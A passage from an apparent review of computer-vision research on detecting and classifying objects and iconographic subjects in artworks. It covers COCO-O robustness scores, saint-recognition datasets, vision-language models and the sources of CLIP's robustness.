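The baseline Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 on COCO, so the line predicts 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.8 on COCO-O. It scored 16.4, an effective robustness of −0.4. DETR, the original detection transformer, scored 42.0 on COCO, so the line predicts 18.9. It scored 17.1, an effective robustness of −1.8.

DETR is therefore the better detector on both test sets but falls further below the line. Its lead over Faster R-CNN shrinks from 4.6 points on COCO to 0.7 on COCO-O, and the remaining lead comes from the weather photographs, where DETR scored 30.0 and Faster R-CNN 25.1. On the five domains of depictions, DETR averages 14.5 and Faster R-CNN 14.7, so the newer design brought no overall improvement there.

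Because the line passes through zero, effective robustness on COCO-O is closely related to the relative drop:

effective robustness = COCO score × (0.55 − relative drop)

DETR's relative drop is 59.3%, and 42.0 × (0.55 − 0.593) again gives −1.8. Any detector that loses 55% of its score has an effective robustness of zero, however well it does on photographs. If two detectors score the same on COCO-O, the one that does worse on photographs has the higher effective robustness, so the measure is best read alongside the COCO-O score.

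### Which parts of a detector matter

A detector like Faster R-CNN has three main parts. The backbone extracts features from the image, the neck combines features from different scales, and the head classifies regions and corrects their boxes. Mao and colleagues changed one part at a time and kept the training settings the same.

| Change to Faster R-CNN | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
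| None | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Neck: PAFPN | 37.5 | 16.8 | −0.1 |
| Neck: NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.0 |
| Head: Cascade | 40.3 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Head: Double-Head | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.6 |
| Backbone: ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.4 |
| Backbone: ResNeXt-101 | 41.2 | 20.0 | +1.4 |

They conclude that the backbone matters most. The evidence is stronger at the top of the range than in this table, where the best head gained 2.2 points on COCO-O and ResNet-101 gained 2.7. PVTv2-B2, which also did better than style transfer, gained 8.5 points. The results were similar for RetinaNet, a one-pass detector, where three newer heads all had an effective robustness slightly below zero and PVTv2-B2 reached +5.1. This supports Boulton and Hall's view that a network's representation of objects limits its performance on art.

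Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the better PVTv2-B2 helped some domains more than others. It added about 12.6 points on both weather and paintings, 8.2 on cartoons, 6.5 on sketches and 2.9 on tattoos. Relative to the ResNet-50 scores, sketches gained the most (66%) and tattoos the least (29%).

The group could not explain why DETR did badly, but they suspect that its learned queries and its one-to-one matching of queries to objects depend heavily on the training photographs, whereas older detectors use hand-designed rules about where boxes may lie. If so, better pretraining seems able to overcome the problem. H-Deformable-DETR, a later transformer detector with a larger backbone and more training data, scored 41.4 on COCO-O, about 15 points above the line.

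Training tricks had smaller effects. The group retrained YOLOX-S, a small one-pass detector, several times, each time leaving out one way of altering the training images. Without MixUp, which blends pairs of images, its COCO-O score fell from 19.8 to 17.7. Random colour changes contributed only 0.3 points. This is surprising if sketches and tattoos are hard because colour is lost, though shifting a photograph's colours may not imitate a colourless drawing well. Longer training had no consistent effect on robustness.

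Training on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to make a detector fail, gave mixed results. Det-AdvProp, which uses such images to improve scores on ordinary photographs, raised the COCO-O score of an EfficientDet detector from 22.0 to 22.9. RobustDet, which uses them to defend against deliberate attacks, lowered the COCO-O score of an SSD detector from 18.7 to 13.7 and its COCO score from 42.0 to 31.0. Resistance to attacks therefore does not guarantee that a detector will work well on art.

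### Pretraining on photographs and on captioned images

Mao and colleagues report that pretraining the backbone on ImageNet makes detectors more robust, but in their results the gain comes entirely from the weather domain. A Faster R-CNN trained from scratch on COCO, with a longer schedule, averaged 16.1 on COCO-O, compared with 16.4 for the pretrained one. Both averaged 14.7 on the five domains other than weather. The detector trained from scratch scored slightly higher on sketches, 10.6 against 9.8. Its weakness on art can't have come from ImageNet, so training on COCO photographs is enough to produce it.

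The method used to pretrain a backbone on ImageNet also affects its scores. SwAV, which learns without labels, gave a higher COCO score than ordinary supervised pretraining (38.6 against 37.4) but a lower COCO-O score (15.5 against 16.4). A more careful supervised recipe raised the COCO score to 40.8 and the COCO-O score to 19.0.

Pretraining on more data brought much larger gains. Among 53 strong detectors, ViTDet-H was the best of those trained only on COCO and the standard ImageNet. It scored 58.7 on COCO and about 34 on COCO-O, and its effective robustness of +7.9 was outside the top ten. EVA, whose backbone has about a billion weights, came first on both test sets, with 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, a relative drop of only 10%.

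Some of these detectors had also learned from images paired with text, including GLIP, the open-vocabulary detector that did well on People-Art. The table compares them with detectors that have the same type of backbone.

| Backbone | Detector | Image-text pretraining | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Cascade Mask R-CNN | No | 51.9 | 25.5 | +2.2 |
| Swin-B | FIBER-B | Yes | 49.5 | 33.7 | +11.4 |
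| Swin-L | DyHead | No | 56.2 | 35.3 | +10.0 |
| Swin-L | DETA | No | 62.9 | 48.5 | +20.2 |
| Swin-L | GLIP-L | Yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 |

FIBER-B scored lower than Cascade Mask R-CNN on photographs but 8 points higher on COCO-O. GLIP-L ranked 25th of the 53 detectors on COCO but third on COCO-O. Its smaller version, GLIP-T, scored 46.6 on COCO and 29.0 on COCO-O, so text alone does not explain the large model's result. DETA, which had extra training data but no captions, scored slightly higher than GLIP-L on COCO-O. The detectors also differ in design and in how many labelled boxes they trained on, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one change.

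The detectors also made different kinds of errors. Mao and colleagues show examples of the boxes that five detectors drew with a confidence above 0.5. Faster R-CNN missed most of the objects. DETR and YOLOX-S found more, but also drew boxes with the wrong class or around no object. GLIP-T was more accurate and even found a very abstract person with an umbrella.

### Detectors since 2023

By 2025, the best detectors scored about as well on COCO-O as on COCO. *DINOv3* reports 66.4 on COCO-O and 65.6 on COCO for its detector with a frozen backbone. In the same comparison, a detector built on PEspatial, another large pre-trained backbone, scores 64.0 and 65.3, and one built on EVA-02, a successor to EVA, scores 63.7 and 65.4. The DINOv3 detector's effective robustness is +36.8, but the older detectors that define the trend line all scored far lower on COCO, so the line is a weak guide to what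 a detector with a COCO score of 65 should achieve on COCO-O.

A higher score on COCO-O than on COCO shows that the 2023 baseline's 56% drop was not due to the images alone. The two sets contain different pictures, so the higher score does not mean that art has become easier than photographs.

DINOv3's backbone learned from images without captions, so this robustness does not require text. Its detector is a DETR-style transformer, which is further evidence that DETR's design was not the main obstacle. However, the backbone has 6.7 billion weights, and only the 100-million-weight detector on top needed training.

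*DINOv3* also compares networks that have the same architecture but were pretrained differently. Of two small ConvNeXt networks, one was trained on a large version of ImageNet with labels and the other was trained to imitate DINOv3. They correctly classified 87.3% and 86.6% of ImageNet photographs, respectively, but 45.0% and 73.7% of the images in ImageNet-R, a set of renditions such as paintings, toys and cartoons. That gap of almost 29 points, despite nearly equal scores on photographs, is strong evidence that pretraining matters a great deal for art. The comparison does not show whether the training method or the training pictures, which may have included art, made the difference.

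### Sketches are no longer the hardest

*DINOv3* reports only average scores for COCO-O, which can hide changes in which domains are hard. As of October 2026, the newest published scores by domain seem to be in *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Its open-vocabulary detector, also called WeDetect, starts from an image-text model like CLIP and then trains on about 20 million images. Other models drew and labelled the boxes on 15 million of these, which came from web collections and other sources. *LLMDet* (2025) gives scores by domain for its own detector and for Grounding DINO, an earlier open-vocabulary detector. All three detectors received the class names as text prompts.

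| Detector | COCO | Weather | Painting | Handmade | Cartoon | Tattoo | Sketch | COCO-O average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 16.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 35.9 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 24.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 48.4 | 44.8 | 43.1 | 30.2 | 40.2 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| LLMDet, Swin-T | 55.6 | 45.3 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
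| WeDetect-Tiny | 44.9 | 44.7 | 42.9 | 28.8 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 44.7 | 38.6 |
| WeDetect-Large | 54.5 | 52.5 | 51.5 | 37.4 | 53.8 | 35.7 | 50.5 | 47.0 |

The COCO scores are not strictly comparable because, as Fu and colleagues note, some detectors had COCO photographs in their training data. The newer LLMDet scores 7 points higher than Grounding DINO on COCO but slightly lower on COCO-O, so a higher score on photographs still does not always mean a higher score on other media. Model size seems to help, since a larger LLMDet with a Swin-L backbone scored 53.2 on COCO-O.

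WeDetect-Tiny and the Faster R-CNN with PVTv2-B2 score nearly the same on COCO photographs, but WeDetect-Tiny is ahead by 28 points on sketches, 21 on cartoons, 14 on tattoos, 7 on both paintings and weather, and 5 on handmade objects. The newer training therefore helped most on drawn images, which had been among the hardest for the older detectors.

As a result, the original order of difficulty no longer holds. For Grounding DINO and LLMDet, weather and paintings are still the easiest, but cartoons and sketches are now easier than handmade objects. WeDetect-Large's scores on cartoons, weather, paintings and sketches are within about three points of one another. Its relative drop on sketches is 7%, compared with 74% for the 2023 baseline, but its drops on handmade objects and tattoos are still 31% and 34%.

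The amount of detail predicted which images were hard for photo-trained detectors but not for detectors trained on broader data. Sketches keep the least detail, yet the more broadly trained detectors have little trouble with them. The handmade-object and tattoo domains both consist of photographs of depictions. A clay dog has the light and surroundings of a real object but the wrong material for a dog, and a tattooed dog is a drawing wrapped around an arm. A detector may find these mixtures harder than a drawing that fills the whole image. Training data with many drawings but few tattoos could also explain the pattern.

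The labels may also cause part of the difficulty with handmade objects. COCO has separate classes for "bear" and "teddy bear", for example, so a detector can locate a hand-sewn bear and still lose points for assigning it the wrong class.

It is less certain which of the two is harder. The mid-sized model, WeDetect-Base, outscored WeDetect-Tiny by 5 to 9 points in every other domain, but on tattoos it scored 22.4, which was 4.7 points lower than Tiny. WeDetect-Large scored 35.7 on tattoos. The small sample, only about 19 tattoos per class, may partly explain these swings.

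## Finding saints, symbols and historical objects in art collections

COCO-O's eighty classes are all things that can be photographed today. Art historians often look for subjects that were never photographed, such as angels or the crucifixion of Jesus, and they want to know who a painted figure is. Painters had no portraits of the saints to work from, so they mostly identified saints by attributes, which are objects tied to a saint's story. Saint Peter holds keys, and Saint Catherine has the wheel that was meant to kill her. A detector can therefore draw correct boxes around a woman and a wheel without identifying the woman as Saint Catherine.

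Iconography is the branch of art history that studies subject matter. Many institutions index their images with Iconclass, a hierarchical coding scheme of more than 28,000 concepts. Codes for the Virgin Mary begin with 11F, those for male saints with 11H and those for female saints with 11HH. The code 73C852 stands for the parable of the rich man and poor Lazarus. The entry for a saint lists possible attributes, which for Mary Magdalene include a book and a crown.

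The position of a figure can matter too. For example, some historians study whether a viewer reading a painting from left to right sees the angel Gabriel or Mary first. An Iconclass code for the whole picture does not contain this information, so a program has to detect both figures to find it.

### Learning a saint without boxes

Catalogues sometimes record that a painting shows Saint Sebastian, but almost never where in the image he appears. With weak supervision, researchers try to train a detector from such image-level labels. According to *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (2021), Crowley and Zisserman used a weakly supervised method to annotate gods and animals on Greek vases. Gonthier and colleagues later applied weak supervision to Christian subjects in *Weakly Supervised Object Detection in Artworks*.

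The IconArt dataset contains 5,955 paintings from Wikimedia Commons, dating from the 11th to the 20th century, with hand-checked labels for which of seven subjects each one shows. Half of the paintings are for training. Only 1,480 of the test paintings have boxes drawn around the subjects, for scoring the results.

The method starts with a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO photographs, which the group did not retrain. For each painting, the network proposes the 300 boxes most likely to contain an object of any kind. It describes each box with a list x of 2,048 numbers and an "objectness" score s, which is roughly the probability that the box contains an object. To learn Saint Sebastian, the program looks for weights w and a constant b that give his boxes high scores:

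box score = (s + 0.01) · (w · x + b)

The label says only whether the saint is somewhere in the painting. If he is, at least one box should contain him, and if he is not, none does. The program therefore uses only the highest-scoring box in each painting. It raises that score in paintings with the saint and lowers it in paintings without him by minimizing

loss = − (1/n₊) Σ₊ tanh(best box score) + (1/n₋) Σ₋ tanh(best box score) + C‖w‖²

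Here Σ₊ sums over the n₊ paintings with the saint, and Σ₋ sums over the n₋ paintings without him. The tanh function keeps each score between −1 and 1, so no single painting can dominate. The last term keeps the weights small. IconArt's training half has 75 paintings with Saint Sebastian and 2,903 without, so dividing by the counts makes each painting of him count about 39 times as much as each painting without him.

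If the boxes around a column, a dog and a bound man in a painting of Sebastian score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the program adjusts the weights to raise the score of the bound man, the highest of the three. If the highest-scoring box in a painting without Sebastian is also a bound man, the program lowers its score. Over many paintings, the weights should settle on whatever the pictures of Sebastian have in common. A bad early choice can reinforce itself, so the program starts from twelve random sets of weights and keeps the result with the lowest loss. When it searches a new painting, it deletes duplicate boxes and reports every remaining box with a positive score.

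This method reached a mean AP50 of 81.6 on VOC photographs, compared with 82.7 for the same network trained with boxes. It scored 50.1 on Watercolor2k, about four points below the best result of Inoue and colleagues. But as with People-Art, the network had already learned these classes from COCO. IconArt is a harder test because none of its subjects is a COCO class.

The table gives the AP for each subject. The whole-image classifier is a separate network that processes the entire picture at once. The other columns show results from a version of the box-based method that also tunes C.

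| Subject | Training paintings | Whole-image classification | Box-based classification | Detection, overlap at least 0.1 | Detection, overlap at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucifixion | 86 | 57.8 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 32.6 |
| Nudity | 956 | 77.4 | 66.3 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| Child Jesus | 755 | 77.2 | 68.9 | 41.2 | 17.7 |
| Saint Sebastian | 75 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| Mary | 1,065 | 81.1 | 71.4 | 46.3 | 4.8 |
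| Angel | 600 | 44.1 | 61.0 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Ruins | 234 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| Mean | – | 62.7 | 59.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 |

The program is much better at recognizing that Mary is in a painting than at drawing a box around her. Its AP for Mary is 71.4 for classification. For detection, it is 46.3 with a very loose overlap rule but only 4.8 at the usual cut-off. Training gives the program no information about how far a figure extends, so if a box around both Mary and the child distinguishes paintings of Mary from the others better than a box around Mary alone, training does not favor the smaller box. Gonthier and colleagues found that the program often selected too large a region, or a whole group of angels instead of one. They add that a part can be more distinctive than the whole, as with nudity.

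The crucifixion was the easiest subject to locate, although only 86 training paintings show it. This is probably because a body on a cross looks much the same from one painter to another. Saint Sebastian had almost as few examples and scored far lower, which the group attributes to his varied poses and the many ways artists painted him.

*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) warns that scores on such datasets can hide failures on the subjects that matter most to historians. In a later version of IconArt with ten classes, beards, angels and nudity account for almost 60% of the boxes, while Saint Sebastian accounts for 1.66%. Mean AP partly avoids this problem because it weights every class equally, but a score pooled over all boxes would mostly reflect performance on the common classes. Attributes are rare too. ArtDL, a dataset of Christian figures, has boxes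 for ten saints and 49 attributes, but lilies, which help to identify some of the saints, make up less than 1% of the boxes.

### Datasets with boxes for historical objects

Two larger datasets provide bounding boxes for training as well as testing. The table gives the best mean scores that the makers of each dataset reported.

| Dataset | Images | Boxes | Classes | Best AP50 | Best AP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
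| IconArt (2018) | 5,955, of which 1,480 have boxes | 3,009 | 7 | 13.2, trained without boxes | – |
| DEArt (2022) | about 15,000 | 105,799 | 69 | 31.2 | – |
| ODOR (2025) | 4,712 | 38,116 | 139 | 36.5 | 22.6 |

The *DEArt* dataset covers European paintings from the 12th to the 18th century. To choose its classes, a Barcelona group started with COCO's eighty and removed the words that a dictionary first records in the 19th century or later. They then searched Wikimedia Commons for categories of the form "Paintings of …" and followed the subcategories, which led them from "humans" to "angels with humans" and so to angels. This produced 963 candidates, which they cut to 69 using vocabularies from heritage institutions. More than fifty of the classes, including dragons and Pegasus, do not occur in photographic datasets.

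The group left out events such as the Annunciation because artists depict them in so many ways. They would rather have a program detect simple objects and infer the event from how the objects relate to each other. IconArt's result for the crucifixion suggests that a program can also learn to recognize some events directly, at least those with a fairly fixed composition.

A Faster R-CNN pre-trained on COCO and then trained on DEArt reached a mean AP50 of 31.2. The group calls this 87% of the state of the art for photographs, which implies a state of the art of about 36. That is too low, because even an ordinary Faster R-CNN scores 37.4 on COCO photographs under the stricter AP50:95.

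On the sixteen classes that DEArt shares with COCO, a detector trained on COCO photographs had a mean AP50 of about 19 on the paintings, and the one trained on DEArt had about 34. The AP rose from 25 to 68 for people, from 12 to 45 for dogs and from 5 to 34 for books, but stayed at 13 or below for small things such as apples, bananas and mice. The COCO detector scored 89 on zebras, perhaps because their stripes look the same in paintings as in photographs, though the collection can't contain many zebras because it ends in the 18th century.

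DEArt also labels the poses of human-like figures, because kneeling or praying can change the meaning of a scene. A separate network trained on these labels had an F-measure of 0.84 for standing figures but only 0.33 for praying and 0.08 for falling figures. It did worst on rare poses, although these may matter most for identifying a story.

The ODOR dataset comes from a project on the history of smell in Europe. *Smelly, Dense, and Spreaded* (Zinnen, Madhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group searched museum and archive websites for artworks likely to contain flowers, food, smoke, drinking vessels and animals. Crowd workers and art historians drew boxes around the objects, and experts checked all of the crowd workers' boxes. Only 12.6% of the images came with an Iconclass code. The labelled objects are spread over the whole canvas, whereas those in older datasets are mostly near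 the centre.

The group's best detector was DINO, a detection transformer, with a large FocalNet-L backbone. It scored an AP50:95 of 22.6, while a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 10.1. The backbone mattered more than the detector design. The Faster R-CNN reached 19.0 with a large transformer backbone, whereas the best alternative detector design with the ResNet-50 reached only 13.3. On COCO-O, too, the backbone mattered most.

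Some of the failures were due to object size, as the best detector scored 40.3 on large objects and 12.2 on small ones. The detectors also confused similar categories. When Zinnen and colleagues accepted any box with the right broad category, such as "flower" instead of the exact species, the score rose from 22.6 to 32.5. On a painted bouquet, the detectors located the blossoms fairly well but often named the wrong flower.

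Neither size nor the number of training examples predicts well which classes fail. Cauliflowers scored 65.0 after 17 training examples, and lizards 67.4 after 31. Grapes scored 13.8 after 1,576, because they hang in bunches and hide one another. Hyacinths scored zero, although they are usually large in the test pictures. Jan Steen jugs, a long-spouted type named after the painter, usually stand apart from other objects and scored 63.0 after 37 examples. These problems would also occur in photographs of a flower market, so painting style does not explain all of the low scores on ODOR.

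### Naming saints with general-purpose models

Since 2021, researchers have also been able to use models that were not trained specifically to recognize saints. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2025) compared image-text models with large vision-language models (LVLMs), which are language models that also take images. The image-text models were CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google. The LVLMs were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

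Each picture showed one saint or the Virgin Mary, and the model had to choose among ten names. Of the pictures, 1,864 came from ArtDL, 863 from a test collection with Iconclass codes, and 718 from Wikidata. In one test the model got only the names, and in another it got the Iconclass descriptions, which list each figure's attributes. The comparison model was a ResNet-50 trained on labelled art from the same source. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

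| Model | ArtDL, names | ArtDL, descriptions | Iconclass set, names | Iconclass set, descriptions | Wikidata, names | Wikidata, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31 | 44 | 40 | 35 | 57 | 57 |
| SigLIP So400m | 54 | 71 | 59 | 53 | 66 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 87 | 75 | 75 | 46 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 90 | 83 | 85 | 46 | 45 |
| Trained ResNet-50 | 84 | – | 40 | – | 44 | – |

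On ArtDL, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the trained network by six points without training on the task. Its much larger lead on the Iconclass set is less informative because the ResNet-50 there had only about 600 training images.

The LVLMs scored 30 to 45 points lower on Wikidata than on the other two sources, while CLIP scored higher on Wikidata than on either of them. The Wikidata paintings are therefore unlikely to be harder in themselves. Spinaci and colleagues found 36 pairs of near-identical images that occur in two of the sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both copies the same name in a third of the pairs and GPT-4o in about a quarter, compared with 86% for the best CLIP test. For example, Gemini recognized Saint Jerome in the ArtDL copy of one painting but took him for Saint Catherine in the Wikidata copy.

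The researchers blame differences in image size and quality, because they used the Wikidata files at their original size. A fault in how the large files reached the LVLMs could have had the same effect. Either way, a museum could not rely on a system whose answers depend on the scan.

They also think the LVLMs were probably trained on images from ArtDL and the Iconclass set. If so, some correct answers may come from having memorized a famous painting and its title. The test is also easier than cataloguing because it excludes paintings with several saints and always offers ten names, one of which is right.

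### Seeing a key and knowing that it means Saint Peter

The descriptions in this experiment partly tested whether the models knew the attributes. On ArtDL, adding a list of attributes raised CLIP's accuracy by 14 points and SigLIP's by 17, but changed GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less than two. One explanation is that the LVLMs already knew which saint carries which object. But the same descriptions lowered CLIP's and SigLIP's scores on the Iconclass set, so the effect is not reliable. The scores also can't show whether a model recognized Peter by his keys, by his usual beard and robe, or by a composition from its training data.

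Jolivet, Terriel and Vidal-Gorène (2026), in *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations*, separated the two kinds of knowledge more directly. They used 9,735 manuscript pages that experts had annotated with TIMEL, a vocabulary for medieval images. TIMEL has descriptive concepts, such as animals and buildings, and interpretative ones, such as a named biblical figure or episode. The dataset's 2,333 concepts are very unevenly spread, and nearly half occur on fewer than ten pages.

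Jolivet and colleagues fine-tuned a small LVLM, Qwen3-VL, to write out the concepts for each page, and compared it with classifiers trained on features from a frozen DINOv3 backbone. The best classifier's top suggestion was correct for 69.6% of the pages, but each page has about ten correct concepts, so a suggestion as simple as an animal could count. The classifiers were best at descriptive concepts, and they cannot invent a label outside the vocabulary. The LVLM covered more of the vocabulary and offered useful guesses for interpretative scenes. The group therefore recommends using the classifier for indexing and the LVLM to propose ideas to an expert.

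One of their failed attempts shows how much the LVLM depended on words. When they replaced the French names of the concepts with arbitrary codes, the model learned to write codes in the right format but not which code belonged to which image. Its ability to use a saint's name presumably came from texts and captions in which the name had a meaning. Similarly, they report that Banar and colleagues found in 2021 that the titles of artworks were a better guide to the right Iconclass code than the features of the images.

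It is also unclear whether a program should use the hierarchy of such a vocabulary. Jolivet and colleagues found that building TIMEL's hierarchy into the classifier reduced the range of concepts it covered. But according to *Iconographic Classification and Content-Based Recommendation for Digitized Artworks* (2026), modelling the hierarchy clearly improved a system that Springstein and colleagues trained on more than 20,000 Iconclass concepts. Springstein and colleagues had about 478,000 images, roughly fifty times as many as Jolivet and colleagues, which may explain the difference.

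Other tests suggest that LVLMs often have the right facts but fail to combine them. *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, asking for each object's title, culture, period, origin and creator. Average scores ranged from 36% to 50%, but the models got all five fields right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. When a model named the right creator, it usually got another field wrong. The models tended to rely on the style an object resembled, which can mislead when, for example, an artist imitated an older tradition. *Pothen* tests attribution rather than iconography, but identifying a saint also requires connecting what is visible to a fact about it.

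Symbols without a fixed meaning are even harder to recognize. In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025), a small study of 38 artworks, experts judged what three open models wrote about emotions. The models had a good deal of knowledge about art history but did not reliably recognize symbols of emotion. The study attributes this to the long chain of inferences needed to work out what a symbol could mean and which meaning fits the whole picture.

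### A museum collection and 120 labels

In *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing*, a group from the IT University of Copenhagen ran GLIP, which had done well on People-Art, over all 6,750 paintings in the National Gallery of Denmark's digital collection. They wanted to build an application that lets visitors browse objects, such as all the painted skulls, and click through to the paintings.

The group first gave GLIP the eighty COCO class names. It found many objects even in crowded scenes, but labelled old books as suitcases and a female warrior's shield as a handbag. People made up 44% of its detections. The researchers then turned to Iconclass for better labels. GLIP could accept only about 120 labels at a time, so they tested candidates on a random sample of the paintings and kept those that fitted the collection. They split "person" into labels such as "man", "woman" and "child", added clothing,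 weapons, musical instruments and religious subjects, and left out details like eyes, which would be too small to display.

With these labels, GLIP drew 109,145 boxes on 6,477 paintings. Men appeared 5,975 times and bird cages five times. To balance the selection and keep the application small, the group kept the boxes with the highest confidence scores, up to 100 for each label, which left 10,775. This probably also removed many of the worst errors.

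A fixed list of labels also creates errors. In a painting of an operation, GLIP labelled a detail of the surgery as a guitar because the list contained nothing closer. It labelled a castle by the sea as a boat, probably because of the ships around it. For saints, the list offered only "saint", "Virgin Mary" and a few other religious names, so the application can't tell Saint Peter from Saint Paul. The list put "wheel" in the vehicle category, so Saint Catherine's wheel would be grouped with cars and carriages.

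The researchers removed the label "non-binary person" altogether because they judged it inaccurate and possibly harmful. It had produced 210 boxes, mostly around children or nude people who looked unhappy. Removing it left the application with only two genders, which they also regretted. They had no checked labels for the collection, so they could not measure how many of the remaining boxes were wrong.

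Instead, they left the mistakes in and asked 22 museum visitors to try the application. Twelve noticed wrong labels, and none said the mistakes bothered them. Several excused the mistakes, pointing out that a spear does look like a flute, and some began to question their own reading of a painting. But one visitor almost accepted that an abstract shape was a skull, then realized the label might be wrong and doubted the other labels too.

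This tolerance may depend on the setting. The visitors were browsing for pleasure, and university researchers had introduced the application to them in a museum, which probably encouraged trust. A historian counting skulls across centuries would need to know the error rate. Some mistakes in other collections would also be offensive. The Copenhagen group cites a commercial image classifier that labelled iron ankle manacles from Australia's convict era as jewellery.

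## CLIP and the artworks in its training data

GLIP found skulls and bird cages in the Danish paintings without any labelled art, and CLIP could name some of the saints in ArtDL. Both models learned from captioned web images, so they may recognize a painted horse because they learned something general about horses, or because they trained on many painted horses. To find out which, researchers have retrained CLIP on modified training data.

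### The scores of 2021

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The researchers gave the model only the class names and compared it with classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. Two of their test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, contain depictions. ImageNet-R consists of renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

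| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3 | 74.7 | 47.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on Instagram images | 86.4 | 80.0 | 59.1 |
| CLIP, given class names only | 76.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| CLIP, with a final classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.4 | 84.2 | 57.4 |

CLIP was 12 points behind the EfficientNet on photographs, but 14 points ahead on ImageNet-R and 13 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, so its scores are not comparable with those in the other columns. Across seven sets of unusual images, including these two, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap that ImageNet classifiers show between ordinary and unusual images. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) found the same pattern in another family of image-text models. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports similar figures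 for the same version of CLIP, with 89.1 on ImageNet-R and 61.0 on ImageNet-Sketch.

CLIP may have learned what a banana looks like across different kinds of depiction, or its 400 million training images may have contained so much art that drawings were already familiar to it. OpenAI's researchers leaned towards the second explanation for CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R, which they thought probably reflected "significant amounts of creative content" in the training data. They noted a similar effect in networks pre-trained on Instagram images, and the Instagram network in the table nearly matches CLIP on sketches.

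For the last row of the table, the researchers kept CLIP's image network unchanged and trained only a final classifier on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose by 9 points on photographs but fell by 5 points on ImageNet-R and by 3 on sketches. The image network had trained on the same art in both cases, so its training data cannot be the only thing that matters. Fitting the classifier to photographs loses some of the robustness that the network's features allow.

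### Captions or pictures?

CLIP had more training images than the ImageNet classifiers, a different mix of images, captions instead of labels, text prompts at test time, and a contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with captions. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

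To isolate the effect of captions, the group needed one set of images with both labels and captions. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so the group recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of these photographs. They then trained one set of networks on the captions, as CLIP does, and another on the class labels. The caption-trained networks did no better on renditions and sketches than label-trained networks with the same accuracy on photographs. Starting the caption training from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

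However, these networks were weak. The best one trained on the recovered captions alone correctly classified 31.5% of ImageNet photographs and 2.7% of the sketches. At such low scores, a modest benefit from captions would be hard to detect.

A second experiment used 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet classifiers when trained on this set. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the network on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unusual test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two were about equally robust, although the first network had used the captions only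 as a source of class names.

The wording of the prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the robustness either. Fang and colleagues concluded that it comes almost entirely from the mix of training images, and that captions help indirectly, by letting researchers use varied images without labelling them. The success of DINOv3, whose backbone learned without captions, fits this conclusion. But a varied mix could mean many kinds of photograph or many kinds of art, and Fang and colleagues' experiments did not separate the two.

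### Removing the look-alikes

A model could do well on ImageNet-Sketch simply because its training data contained the same sketches or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They used LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, in place of OpenAI's private training data. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP classified 69% of the sketches correctly when LAION contained a copy, and 35% when it contained nothing similar.

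To measure similarity, the group used the vectors that a trained CLIP model assigns to images. The similarity s of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. For each test image t, the program finds the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set. It then deletes a LAION image x if

s(t, x) > highest s(t, z) for any ImageNet training image z

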